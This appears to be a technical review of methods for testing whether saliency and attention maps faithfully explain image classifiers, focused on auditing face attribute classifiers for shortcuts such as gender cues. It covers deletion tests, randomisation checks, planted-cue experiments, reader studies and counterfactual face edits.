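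The comparison also varies the network along with the method. As a control, Jia and colleagues applied RISE, which treats the network as a black box, to all four networks. On the wafers its scores ranged only from 0.091 to 0.130, so the networks responded similarly to removal and the gap came mostly from the maps. Resolution may explain part of that gap. The wafer images are 64 pixels wide, which leaves the Swin transformer a final grid of 2 by 2 cells, whereas rollout had 16 by 16. Grad-CAM on a face classifier has 49 cells, so its poor result on wafers may not apply to faces.

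A broader benchmark suggests that a ranking of methods on one network is weak evidence about their ranking on another, so an auditor can't simply look up the best method. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran 13 methods on eight networks with the same 1,000 photographs. They ranked the methods on each network by how often the brightest point of the map fell inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, and it was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and a transformer with a simplified form of attention.

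Rollout could be applied to only one of the eight networks. On that network its maps were the most stable, meaning they changed least when the researchers altered the photograph slightly. But the brightest point of its maps fell inside the box 64 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a random point, 83 percent for AttnLRP and 93 percent for Grad-CAM. A nearly uniform map can hardly change, so stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness.

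Nishankar and colleagues also used faithfulness correlation, a popular score that changes random sets of pixels and checks whether the output moves more when the map gives those pixels more weight. The score did not separate the methods (p = 0.57), and it varied far more between photographs than between methods. Each change affected only 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the picture, which is probably too few to move the output noticeably. The benchmark also took the absolute value of every map, so evidence against an answer counted as evidence for it. This could put methods with signed maps, such as AttnLRP, at a disadvantage.

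### A face with a patch over it

Jia and colleagues' reversal points to the main objection to these tests, which also applies to occlusion maps. A covered face is unlike anything in CelebA, so the probability may fall because of the patch itself rather than the missing evidence.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50 with over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They varied only the fill that replaced the removed regions, using noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and several others, and the methods' ranking by deletion score changed with the fill.

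The same thing happens in a model simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the logit is three times the brightness of patch A plus the brightness of patch B, and the two brightness values are 0.6 and 0.9. Painting A black lowers the logit by 1.8 and painting B black lowers it by 0.9, so the best map ranks A first. With a mid-grey fill of 0.5, the same model and photograph give drops of 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so the best map ranks B first.

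Picard and colleagues prove a more general version for linear models. When the test replaces deleted parts with zeros, RISE, occlusion and two gradient methods that account for the input values get the best possible deletion score. When the test adds random noise instead, plain gradients do. A test can therefore favour methods that resemble it. RISE blacks out parts of the picture, which may be one reason it did so well when Jia and colleagues replaced parts of wafer images with zeros.

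Insertion rankings were much steadier across fills, but the reason is not reassuring. About 80 percent of the insertion score built up while the pictures were still far from natural ones, while a similar share of the deletion score built up on pictures fairly close to natural ones. Picard and colleagues think that insertion favours whichever map most quickly makes the pictures look familiar to the network. On a face, that could be a map that restores the eyes and the head's outline first, whatever the attribute.

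They also found that the network confidently predicted a class for images that contained only fill. No fill is neutral, and on faces some could imitate an attribute. A black patch over the eyes might look like sunglasses and raise the logit for "eyeglasses", so the deletion test would penalise a map for ranking the right region first.

Filling removed regions with an extreme value can make every map look no better than a random order. Poolpol and colleagues first used a "black" that was darker than anything in their scans. Removing regions in a random order scored 0.355, and the six class-specific methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358. When they used the darkest value in each scan instead, the random order scored 0.476 and Grad-CAM scored 0.323. The extreme patches apparently disrupted the network wherever they were placed.

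### Retraining, blurring, inpainting and masking

One reply is to train a network on covered pictures, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The researcher covers the top-ranked pixels in every training and test photograph, trains a new network on the result, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has seen many covered pictures, a fall in accuracy suggests that the missing pixels held information about the label. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several methods did little better than a random ranking in this test. Later work showed that covering pixels with a fixed fill can distort the results even after retraining.

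The bigger problem for a face audit is that ROAR tests a different network from the one being audited. If the original network uses the lips to predict lipstick, a new network trained with the lips covered can use the gender rule instead. It would lose only about five percentage points of accuracy, so a correct map would look poor. The new network can also learn a cue created by the removal itself. If the maps cover the mouth in "yes" images and the eyes in "no" images, the position of the hole reveals the label. ROAR shows where the data contain information that nothing else replaces, but it doesn't show which information a particular classifier uses.

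Blurring keeps the picture closer to a natural photograph, but it removes less. Jia and colleagues suggest that this explains their reversal, because a blurred defect on a wafer can still be recognisable. On a face, the effect should depend on the attribute. A strong blur would probably erase thin eyeglass frames, but red lips would still be a red patch. A lipstick map could fail a test that uses blurring because the blur left the lipstick in place.

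Inpainting uses a program to fill the hole with plausible content. Picard and colleagues found that this doesn't solve the problem either. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also produced less natural pictures. On a face, the program may well also paint a mouth with lipstick if the eyes and skin suggest makeup. The auditor can avoid this by specifying bare lips, which turns the test into a realistic edit.

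Picard and colleagues propose filling removed regions with an artificial image generated separately for each network. This image leaves every feature in the next-to-last layer at zero, and they report a better balance between removing information and keeping the picture familiar. In a face classifier with a single final layer, zero features leave only the bias, so every completely covered photograph would get the same answer. That is a sensible end point for a prediction of "bald", but a prediction of "not bald" would stay unchanged.

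Transformers allow a cleaner solution, attention masking, which excludes the chosen patches from the attention calculation. The network never receives them, so the auditor needs no fill. In the breast scan study, masking separated the best methods from a random order by about 0.18, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled option. It can't be used with a ResNet, whose filters need a value for every pixel.

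Averaging over several fills is also common. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which introduces a new attribution method, averages its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. This keeps the result from depending on one unlucky fill, but separate scores are more informative because an average can hide a disagreement between fills. In Jia and colleagues' wafer test, the average over the two fills is 0.457 for the vision transformer and 0.523 for the ResNet. These averages suggest a modest win for rollout and hide its loss under blur.

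### Replacing the learned weights

Randomisation checks leave the photograph intact, so they don't create unnatural pictures. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced them in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) after noticing that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a classifier. Such a map can look convincing even if it contains no information about the model.

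"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two randomisation tests. In the model test, the researcher replaces the network's weights with random values, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compares each new map with the original. In the data test, the researcher shuffles the training labels, trains a network until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map stays the same in either test, it can't explain what the model learned from the labels.

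Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at each layer on the way back to the image, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, gave mixed results. A bird was still recognisable in their maps after several blocks of layers were randomised. The rank correlation also stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values, but fell to about zero almost at once when they included the signs. The result can therefore depend on how similarity is measured. By one common measure of visual structure, even Grad-CAM's maps stayed as similar to the originals as those of the methods that failed, perhaps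 because coarse, smooth maps tend to resemble each other.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test attention weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies their model-randomisation test to a transformer designed to produce its own maps. It interprets the low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation as evidence that they show what the model sees, but the test shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights, not that they depend on them in the right way.

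Randomising only the final layer makes the classifier's predictions random. This would change Grad-CAM's map but not rollout's, because rollout doesn't use that layer.

### Criticism of the check

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can determine whether a method passes the model randomisation test. If each image contains only one centred object, a random network may respond mainly to that object, and a trained network should too. The two networks' maps will then be similar even if the method works perfectly.

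Yona and Greenfeld tested this with tasks in which the correct map was known and differed from the map of a random network. In one task, each picture combined two objects, such as a cup of espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. This time Guided Backpropagation passed, highlighting the relevant object in the trained network and both objects in the random one. They conclude that the earlier failure may have come from the tasks, and that the check is too weak to choose between methods, because both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients pass a careful version of it.

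Cropped face photographs are the kind of image they warn about. Each contains one centred face, so a map for "male" could look similar before and after the model is randomised without being wrong. Attributes at the edge of the picture, such as hats and necklaces, should give a clearer result.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that a map of pure noise gets close to the best possible score on the randomisation check's usual similarity measure, because two unrelated noise patterns have nothing in common. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which may help them pass the check.

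Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the upper layers preserves much of a network's behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to a plain wall, no upper layers can make the output depend on it. A faithful map should leave the wall dark both before and after randomisation, so some similarity between the two maps is correct. The effect is stronger in a ResNet, because its skip connections carry information around each block of layers. When they randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated. A face classifier built on a ResNet would probably behave the same way.

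The two kinds of test can contradict each other. Guided Backpropagation did worse than three gradient methods in the randomisation check but substantially better when Binder and colleagues covered regions with blurred patches. The second result doesn't prove Guided Backpropagation is faithful, because the blurred patches have their own problems. A map that always highlights edges might also do well in a deletion test because most classifiers need edges. On faces, a map that highlighted the eyes, nose and mouth for every attribute could do well for the same reason.

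*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the result of a randomisation test also depends on how the random weights are drawn. But the critics don't dispute that a map should depend on the model. If a map stays the same when the whole network is randomised, that is still a reason to stop relying on it. Moderate similarity after randomising a few layers is not enough reason.

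### A minimum set of checks

An auditor can test a map on a face classifier with five checks, and should set the margins before seeing any results. Testing 1,000 photographs with 20 removal steps, two fills and four orders of removal takes 160,000 runs, about as many as one pass through CelebA's training images.

1. **Cover the whole photograph.** For each fill, run the classifier on a completely covered picture. If it gives the original answer with nearly the same logit, the deletion test can't assess maps for that answer. This is most likely for common answers such as "not bald".
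2. **Randomise the weights.** Randomise the final layer, then the whole network, and repeat with several random draws. The check fails if the map for "wearing hat" still singles out the top of the head in a fully random network. If randomising only the final layer changes nothing, the map isn't specific to an attribute.
3. **Compare the map with simple alternatives.** Run the deletion test in the map's order, in a random order, from the centre outwards, and in the order of the network's average map over all attributes. The centre matters because Ayyar and colleagues found that a map with one central bright spot scored 1.26 on ImageNet, compared with 0.02 for a random map, and faces are even more consistently centred. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruned transformers, compares each map with a random one on the same photograph, which removes differences between easy and hard pictures.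 A map fails if it is no better than the best of the alternatives.
4. **Watch a second attribute.** Choose photographs of people who wear both lipstick and eyeglasses, and cover regions in the order of the lipstick map. Record both logits at every step, each as a share of its total fall from the intact to the covered picture. If they fall equally fast, the test is damaging the face in general and says nothing particular about lipstick. "Heavy makeup" would be a poor second attribute, because it may well depend on the lips too.
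5. **Change the fill.** Repeat the deletion test with a fill of a different kind, for example the average colour and then a strong blur, or attention masking if the network is a transformer. The result is unreliable if the map's lead over the alternatives disappears or reverses. The auditor should then look at the covered faces to see whether one fill left the attribute visible or imitated it.

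## Testing whether maps, and the people who read them, find a known shortcut

A map can pass deletion and randomisation tests and still fail to reveal a shortcut, and people can miss a shortcut that a map does reveal. To test for both problems, researchers train a model on data in which a planted cue almost always goes with the label, then check whether the audit identifies the cue. For example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* adds a watermark to the bottom right corner of every CelebA photograph, bold on most smiling faces and faint on most others. In the maps for the resulting "smiling" classifier, a bold watermark counts strongly towards "yes", and on some smiling faces the mouth hardly counts.

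The researcher knows which cue is in the data, but the model may not have learned to use it. The researcher can check by adding the cue to new pictures and seeing whether the model's predictions change. The experiment also needs a second model trained on data without the cue. If the maps highlight the cue for both models, the result for the second model is a false alarm.

### The bird score on Waterbirds

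Serianni and colleagues tested Attention-IoU on Waterbirds before applying it to faces. They varied the share of training birds shown on the matching background. The background gives no information about the label at 50 percent and predicts it perfectly at 100 percent. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks at each setting and tested them all on images with half the birds on the matching background. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the 20 networks.

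| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy | Mask score for the bird |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.21 ± 0.10 | 0.42 ± 0.03 |

The mask score moves in the right direction, and the average maps spread from the bird to its surroundings. But the score falls by 42 percent while accuracy falls by 74 percent, which contradicts Serianni and colleagues' claim that the fall in the score "almost exactly mirrors" the proportional fall in accuracy. The score is therefore a better guide to the direction of a bias than to its size.

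There was little reason to expect the two falls to match, because the score doesn't start from zero. A map that weights every part of the picture equally would score 0.42 for a bird that fills about 15 percent of it. If the birds are roughly that size, the networks in the second row may have given the bird no more weight than an equal area of background.

The mask score varies little between networks trained in the same way, so it separates the two settings at least as clearly as accuracy does, even though it falls less. It also requires only an outline of the bird, so an auditor could notice a problem without already suspecting the background. But Waterbirds is an easy case, because the cue is in every picture and never overlaps with the bird, whereas cues for gender can overlap with the lips.

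### Planted cues on faces

Sarridis and colleagues planted shortcuts in CelebA by selecting photographs in which one attribute agreed with gender or age 99 percent of the time. In the lipstick experiment, 99 percent of the women wore lipstick and 99 percent of the men did not. They trained a gender or age classifier on each selection, then ran FaceX on test photographs in which the planted attribute was no longer correlated with gender or age. The table shows where that attribute's region ranked among the 19 regions.

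| Planted cue | Rank, gender classifier | Rank, age classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 1 | 1 |
| Smile | 1 | 1 |
| Necklace | 2 | 1 |
| Blond hair | 3 | 2 |
| Earrings | 5 | 1 |
| Eyeglasses | 6 | 3 |

The mean rank is 2.25, whereas a random order would give about 10. The worst result is for eyeglasses in the gender classifier, where the eyes, eyebrows and nose ranked highest. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that the classifier focused on areas near or behind the glasses because it had only 3,114 training photographs of people wearing them, compared with 5,322 for the age classifier. An auditor who saw the eyes at the top of the list might still think of glasses.

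The gender results are less impressive when compared with the two gender models that the same researchers trained without planted cues. Planting a cue moved the lips, necklace and earrings at most one place from their ranks in the ordinary CelebA model, and earrings ranked higher in the FairFace model than in the model with planted earrings. Only hair moved far, from 18th place to third. The ordinary CelebA model may well use lipstick, in which case the lips rightly rank first in both models, but the experiment can't show that the planted correlation put them there.

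Sarridis and colleagues planted two cues at once in 12 further experiments. The higher-ranked of the two cue regions had a mean rank of 1.25, and the lower-ranked one had a mean rank of 6.67. Random ranks would average about 6.7 and 13.3, so both results are better than chance, but the lower-ranked region was often far down the list. When they planted a smile and a necklace in the gender data, one region ranked first and the other twelfth.

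They attribute this to a model needing only one good cue and tending to learn the easier one. They make the same point about the earrings experiment, where the gender classifier focused on the lips, possibly because most women with earrings also wear lipstick and lipstick is easier to learn. They acknowledge that a model may not use the cue it was given, and that they score FaceX as if it did because they have no better ground truth. A low rank can therefore mean that the map missed the cue or that the model didn't use it. Adding earrings to photographs of men would have helped to distinguish these cases.

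In another experiment, they planted blond hair as a cue for "female" and then applied a training method designed to reduce reliance on a known cue. Activation on the hair and eyebrows dropped sharply. This is better evidence for FaceX than a single rank, because only the training changed while the target, the cue and the audit method stayed the same.

### Shortcuts the auditor doesn't suspect

In these experiments the researchers knew which region to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the auditor does not know. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. They gave the training pictures of one class a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background.

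Unlike the FaceX experiments, these included a check that the model used the cue. The researchers took pictures that the model did not assign to the chosen class, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They treated a model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85 percent of predictions switched, and as clean if less than 10 percent switched for every cue.

When two maps are compared, a visual similarity score of 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ideal map for a model that relies on the tag highlights only the tag. The table gives the results for the tag.

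| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands: shortcut model and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands: clean model and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hands: the two models, pictures without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Dogs: shortcut model and ideal map | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs: clean model and ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

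The maps highlight the tag whether or not the model relies on it. For dogs, the plain gradient maps of the clean model were even closer to the ideal map than those of the shortcut model, so an auditor could learn almost nothing from a bright tag. The blurred background was even harder to detect. On the hand X-rays, the shortcut model's maps scored between 0.13 and 0.21 against the ideal map, so an auditor would probably miss the blur even when looking for it.

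The third row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this situation. That is clear for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps were much the same for both models. The maps from the other three methods did differ, scoring below 0.4, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale. The difference may still be useless in practice, because an auditor usually has no clean model to compare with, and two clean models might differ just as much.

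The study didn't include Grad-CAM or faces, and Grad-CAM's coarser maps might raise fewer false alarms over small marks. The problem of the missing cue applies to any method, though, because a map of a face without earrings can't highlight earrings. *Reproducibility study* makes the same argument about individual maps and describes a method called SpRAy, which computes maps for a large set of pictures and groups similar ones into clusters. A person then has to inspect only a few maps from each cluster. In a set of handwritten digits where half the zeros were red, the maps for zeros formed two clusters, one for decisions based on colour and one for decisions based on shape. But SpRAy worked poorly on complex features and very rare groups, and CelebA's gender shortcuts involve both.

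Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusion that maps are uninformative about unsuspected shortcuts. They first show that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In an artificial example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965, while perfect maps scored 1.

They then replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without, on simple pictures of geometric shapes. The classifier learned from the maps of 70 models of each kind, then sorted the maps of the remaining 60 models by whether the model had the shortcut. With maps from integrated gradients, it was right 72 to 83 percent of the time on one dataset and 99 to 100 percent on the other, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the second dataset, it did almost as well with pictures that lacked the cue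 and belonged to an unaffected class, where a person would see no obvious sign of a problem.

Cardozo and colleagues show that the maps can contain evidence of a shortcut, which is compatible with the finding that people don't notice it. However, an auditor can't easily use this evidence, because training a classifier to detect it takes many example models with the same shortcut, and anyone who can build those already suspects the cue. Their classifier may also have picked up some other side effect of training on altered pictures.

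### Whether readers reject a faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants saw a dog breed classifier's answers with or without explanations and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend the classifier. The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts.

Without explanations, the median rating for the shortcut model was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, with or without the warning. The maps created some doubt, since the clean model got a 4 with the same kind of map, but the typical reader was still neutral about a model they should have rejected. The only median below 3 came from people who had the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly an output responds to a concept the tester has chosen, such as the tag. TCAV can reveal a shortcut only if someone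 thinks to test for that concept.

In a larger experiment with faces, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020, *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*) asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Most participants also saw the prediction of an accurate model, and some saw a map said to explain it. The map came from the accurate model, from a model with a planted shortcut, or from a program that drew random blobs near the edge of the picture. The researchers planted the shortcut by making the background brighter the older the person was. The maps from that model often highlighted the background as well as the face.

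| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the maps (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and the model's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and the shortcut model's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The predictions helped, but no kind of map had a statistically significant effect on people's accuracy or on how closely they followed the model. Presenting the model as a fallible teammate called Pat reduced the error to 8.0 years, the same as showing its real maps. One participant noticed that the highlights were "totally out of whack, like on the wall", but most people who saw random maps still rated them fairly well. The rating question covered both how easy the maps were to understand and how reasonable they seemed, so some high ratings may only mean that the maps were easy to read.

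This experiment provides limited evidence about audits because participants were asked to guess ages, not to look for faults in the model. Every prediction came from the accurate model, so it was sensible to follow it even when the map looked strange. The experiment was also designed to detect differences of about one year, so it could have missed a smaller effect. It does show that people who use a model for a purpose other than auditing are unlikely to discover a shortcut just from seeing its maps.

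One additional condition gave encouraging results for averaged maps. The researchers counted by hand which regions were highlighted in 200 maps, then gave some participants a short written summary, which noted, for example, that the areas around the eyes were important. These participants improved by about 1.2 years without seeing any predictions, compared with 1.8 years for people who saw the predictions. Individual maps without predictions had only small effects that were not statistically significant.

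### What people need to see

John and colleagues ran a survey in which participants said whether the person in each image was male or female, or happy or sad. The researchers took 12 photographs for gender and 12 for expression, and darkened the regions that each of four mapping methods highlighted, which gave 96 images. They report 154 participants in the text and 143 in a figure caption. They counted wrong answers in a method's favour, reasoning that darkening the regions a good map highlights would hide the most important ones. The researchers' own maps caused the most errors.

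The result shows which regions people need to see, which may not be the regions the model uses. Suppose a classifier predicts "smiling" entirely from a watermark in the corner of the image. A faithful map would darken only the watermark, and everyone would still answer correctly. A map that wrongly marked the mouth would cause many errors and be judged the better map. The gender model's unexpected reliance on the corners of the eyes suggests that people and models can rely on different regions in practice.

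The problem remains even when a model's answers agree well with people's. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained several networks to predict people's ratings of how authentic an image looked. The networks predicted the ratings well, but their maps did not identify the cues behind people's judgements.

### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

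More recent studies haven't changed this conclusion much. The closest to a face audit is *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025), in which 31 medical geneticists diagnosed genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces, first unaided and then with a ResNet-50's predictions. Thirteen of them also saw saliency maps and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth. The researchers deliberately included six photographs that the network got wrong.

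Each change from a wrong diagnosis to a right one counted as +1, and each change in the other direction as −1. When the network was right, the average score was 0.19 for specialists who saw only its predictions and 0.15 for those who also saw maps. When it was wrong, both groups averaged about −0.21, so the maps did not reduce the harm from wrong predictions, even for specialists. Confidence fell slightly more after a wrong prediction among specialists who had seen maps, but the groups were too small to establish a difference. On a scale from −2 to +2, the group with maps rated the usefulness of the predictions at 0.54 and that of the saliency maps at −0.44.

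The network's errors came from ordinary training, not a planted shortcut. The study therefore tests whether maps expose individual mistakes, which is a different task from finding a cue that a model uses across many faces. A map can look sensible even when the prediction is wrong. In one case, the network diagnosed the wrong syndrome with 89.5 percent probability while the map highlighted the eyebrows, which can be characteristic of the correct syndrome.

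*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) comes nearer to testing whether people understand a model. In its experiments, 1,150 online workers studied five examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its output on seven new pictures. Some saw explanations with the examples, some saw none, and a control group saw maps unrelated to the classifier. The control group did worse than the people who saw no explanations, whereas bad maps had done no clear harm in the age experiment. This is probably because people guessing ages can ignore a map, but people have to take it seriously when their task is to predict the model's behaviour.

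Many other studies use people to judge how well a map communicates. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asks 43 people to name an object from the part of a picture that a map keeps, which again tests what people need to see. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants say which object a map refers to. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) measures plausibility, since it has 65 graduate students rate whether a map gives enough information and makes them trust the answer. *SketchXplain* (2026) asks which facial expression a visualisation conveys, and notes that this differs from inferring what the AI would have predicted.

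*DEXTER* (2025) is closer to a planted-shortcut test. It introduces a program that writes reports on what a classifier responds to. One hundred online workers read reports on classifiers trained with and without gender bias, and rated how well the reports reflected whether bias was present. But the workers read text rather than maps, and they knew from the question what to look for.

### A planted test for a face audit

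An auditor can use planted shortcuts to measure how reliable a particular audit is, including how well the person reading the maps spots shortcuts. The auditor trains twenty classifiers of the same network type as the one under audit, ten with various planted cues and ten without, and confirms that each of the first ten uses its cue. A colleague who doesn't know which classifiers have planted cues then reads the maps and names the cue behind any shortcut they find.

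False alarms matter as much as successes. Suppose one reader flags nine of the ten shortcut models but also seven of the clean ones. Only 9 of the 16 flags are right, which is barely better than guessing. A second reader flags six shortcut models and one clean model. This reader misses more shortcuts, but six of the seven flags are right, so their warnings deserve more attention. If they don't flag a model, that is only weak evidence that it is clean.

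The planted cues should include one that is missing from many faces, such as earrings, and one with no clear location, such as a change in brightness, because finding every watermark shows only that the audit works for small, visible marks in a fixed place. Cues to gender are spread over the whole face, so the most relevant test for the lipstick audit would plant a strong correlation between gender and an attribute that normally has little to do with it.

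## Confirming a finding by changing the face or the training data

An auditor can test whether a classifier uses a cue by adding it to new photographs, even if nobody planted the cue. A map that is bright over the mouth doesn't show whether the classifier uses lip colour or the absence of a moustache. A deletion test doesn't either, because it removes both cues at once. If the auditor adds lipstick and changes nothing else, a large change in the logit would suggest that the classifier uses lip colour.

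Auditors use the attention map to form a hypothesis about which region of the face drives a prediction, then test it by editing the face. They need the map because they could edit a face in thousands of ways but can try only a few.

### Redrawing one feature

Inpainting is the most direct way to edit a photograph. The auditor marks the lips, and an image-generating program redraws that area to fit a description such as "red lipstick" or "bare lips". Pixels outside the marked area can stay unchanged. Inside it, the program may also change the shape of the lips, part them slightly or leave a faint seam at the edge. The auditor can reduce this problem by redrawing the lips twice, once bare and once with lipstick, and comparing the two results instead of comparing either with the original. Unintended changes that appear in both pictures then largely cancel out.

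Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, took similar precautions when they tested commercial services that label the content of whole photographs. Their program redrew each face in seven versions, from more feminine to more masculine. They kept only the changes to the skin of the face, so the hair and background stayed the same, and they held correlated attributes such as smiling fixed. The program also redrew the neutral version, so every comparison was between redrawn faces.

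For each label, they divided the share of photographs that received it by the share for the neutral version, then fitted a line through the seven values. The slope for "scientist" in IBM's service was 0.254, so each unit of added masculinity raised the label's frequency by about a quarter of its neutral level. Google's slope for "nurse" was −0.073, and Clarifai's slope for "receptionist" was −0.268.

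Joo and Kärkkäinen say that the slopes closely follow the real gender gaps in many occupations, but there are exceptions. For example, IBM's service used "laborer" and "workman" slightly more often as the faces became more feminine. The paper lists only slopes that were statistically significant and above a minimum size, so a typical label probably changed less than those listed. The scale ran from −2 to 2, but the program was trained only on values between −1 and 1, so the outermost faces exaggerate gender cues beyond anything in the training data.

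### A lipstick edit beside the map

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor tests two networks on photographs of women without lipstick. The auditor makes three versions of each photograph: one with the lips redrawn bare, one with the lips redrawn with lipstick, and one with the same lipstick plus thicker eyebrows and stubble on the jaw. The map score is the share of the lipstick map that falls on the lips in the second version, for which both networks usually predict "yes".

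| Average over the women | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Map's share on the lips | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Logit with bare lips | 1.3 | −1.4 |
| Logit with lipstick | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Change from adding lipstick | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Further change from brows and stubble | −2.2 | −0.3 |

The edits show that network B is better, although network A looks better on the maps. Network B's answer depends on the lipstick and hardly on the other features. Network A predicts "wearing lipstick" for these women whether or not they wear any, and giving them thicker brows and stubble is enough to change its answer to "no".

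Both map scores are still possible. In network A, the cells over the lips also cover the skin above them, where a moustache would be, so smooth skin there could produce the bright spot. In network B, cells over the nose and chin may respond to lip colour because their receptive fields include the mouth. The map also shows how the evidence is divided across the face, while the edit measures how far the logit moves when one feature changes.

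Each woman serves as her own comparison, so the average change is fairly precise. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1.0, testing 500 women gives a standard error of about 0.04, and even network A's change of 0.3 is clearly above zero. The auditor therefore has to decide beforehand how large a change must be to matter, for example large enough to reverse a typical answer.

Edits also help with rare groups. The lipstick audit included too few men with lipstick to give a separate result for them, but the auditor can add lipstick to every man in the test set. If lipstick raised network B's logit by 2.6 for women but only 0.9 for men, the network would be using the lips but giving them less weight on masculine faces, a difference that a single average would hide.

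### Faces from a generator

An auditor can use a generative adversarial network (GAN) to create faces of people who don't exist, instead of editing photographs. The GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers, called a code, into a picture. Moving the code in a particular direction changes the picture gradually, for example by making the person look older. The original and changed pictures form a counterfactual pair, and running the classifier on both shows what it would have predicted if that feature had been different.

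Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, used this method to test a "smiling" classifier trained on CelebA. To find the direction for an attribute, they took the codes of 800 faces with it and 800 without it, fitted a boundary between the two groups, and moved at right angles to the boundary. They balanced the groups for smiling so that the direction wouldn't include a smile. If $G$ is the generator, $f$ the classifier's probability of "smiling", $z$ a code and $d$ the direction, the classifier's sensitivity is

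$$S(d) = \text{mean over } z \text{ of } \left[ f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z)) \right]$$

This average can be zero even when the edit matters, because increases on some faces can cancel decreases on others. The researchers therefore also counted how often the prediction changed from "not smiling" to "smiling" and the reverse.

Changing the apparent age, hair colour, makeup or stubble reversed some of the classifier's smile predictions even though the mouth looked nearly the same. The average probability changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit, and it changed more for faces that started with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Ordinary test results on real photographs had suggested a link with makeup. The classifier wrongly predicted a smile for 19.0 percent of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and 12.3 percent of those without it. But people with and without makeup differ in many other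 ways, and comparing error rates can't separate the effect of makeup from those differences.

Denton and colleagues chose not to edit faces along CelebA's "male" label. Such an edit would change several features that people read as signs of gender, and the researchers worried that presenting it would reinforce the idea that men and women should look a certain way. They recommend editing mostly objective features instead. Such edits also suit an audit, because a change in the logit is easier to interpret after thickening the eyebrows than after making the whole face more masculine.

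### Edits that change too much

The generator learned from CelebA, so it also learned CelebA's correlations. When Denton and colleagues moved codes in the direction for heavy makeup, the hair sometimes changed length or a beard appeared or disappeared. A large sensitivity can therefore mean that the classifier responds to makeup or to something else that changed with it. The researchers suggested asking people which differences they see between the two pictures, but only inspected the pictures themselves.

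Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) collected such judgements on a large scale in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They tested two ResNet-50 gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, with sets of eight generated faces that varied in skin colour, hair length and gender. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They reduced this effect by adjusting each attribute's direction so that moving the code along it no longer moved the code along the others.

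They then paid people to rate every face for gender, skin colour, hair length and other attributes, and used these ratings instead of the generator's intended settings. In one case the generator was supposed to produce a woman, but people saw a man. The study collected about 520,000 ratings in about ten hours, at 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200 in total. A smaller audit of one attribute would cost much less.

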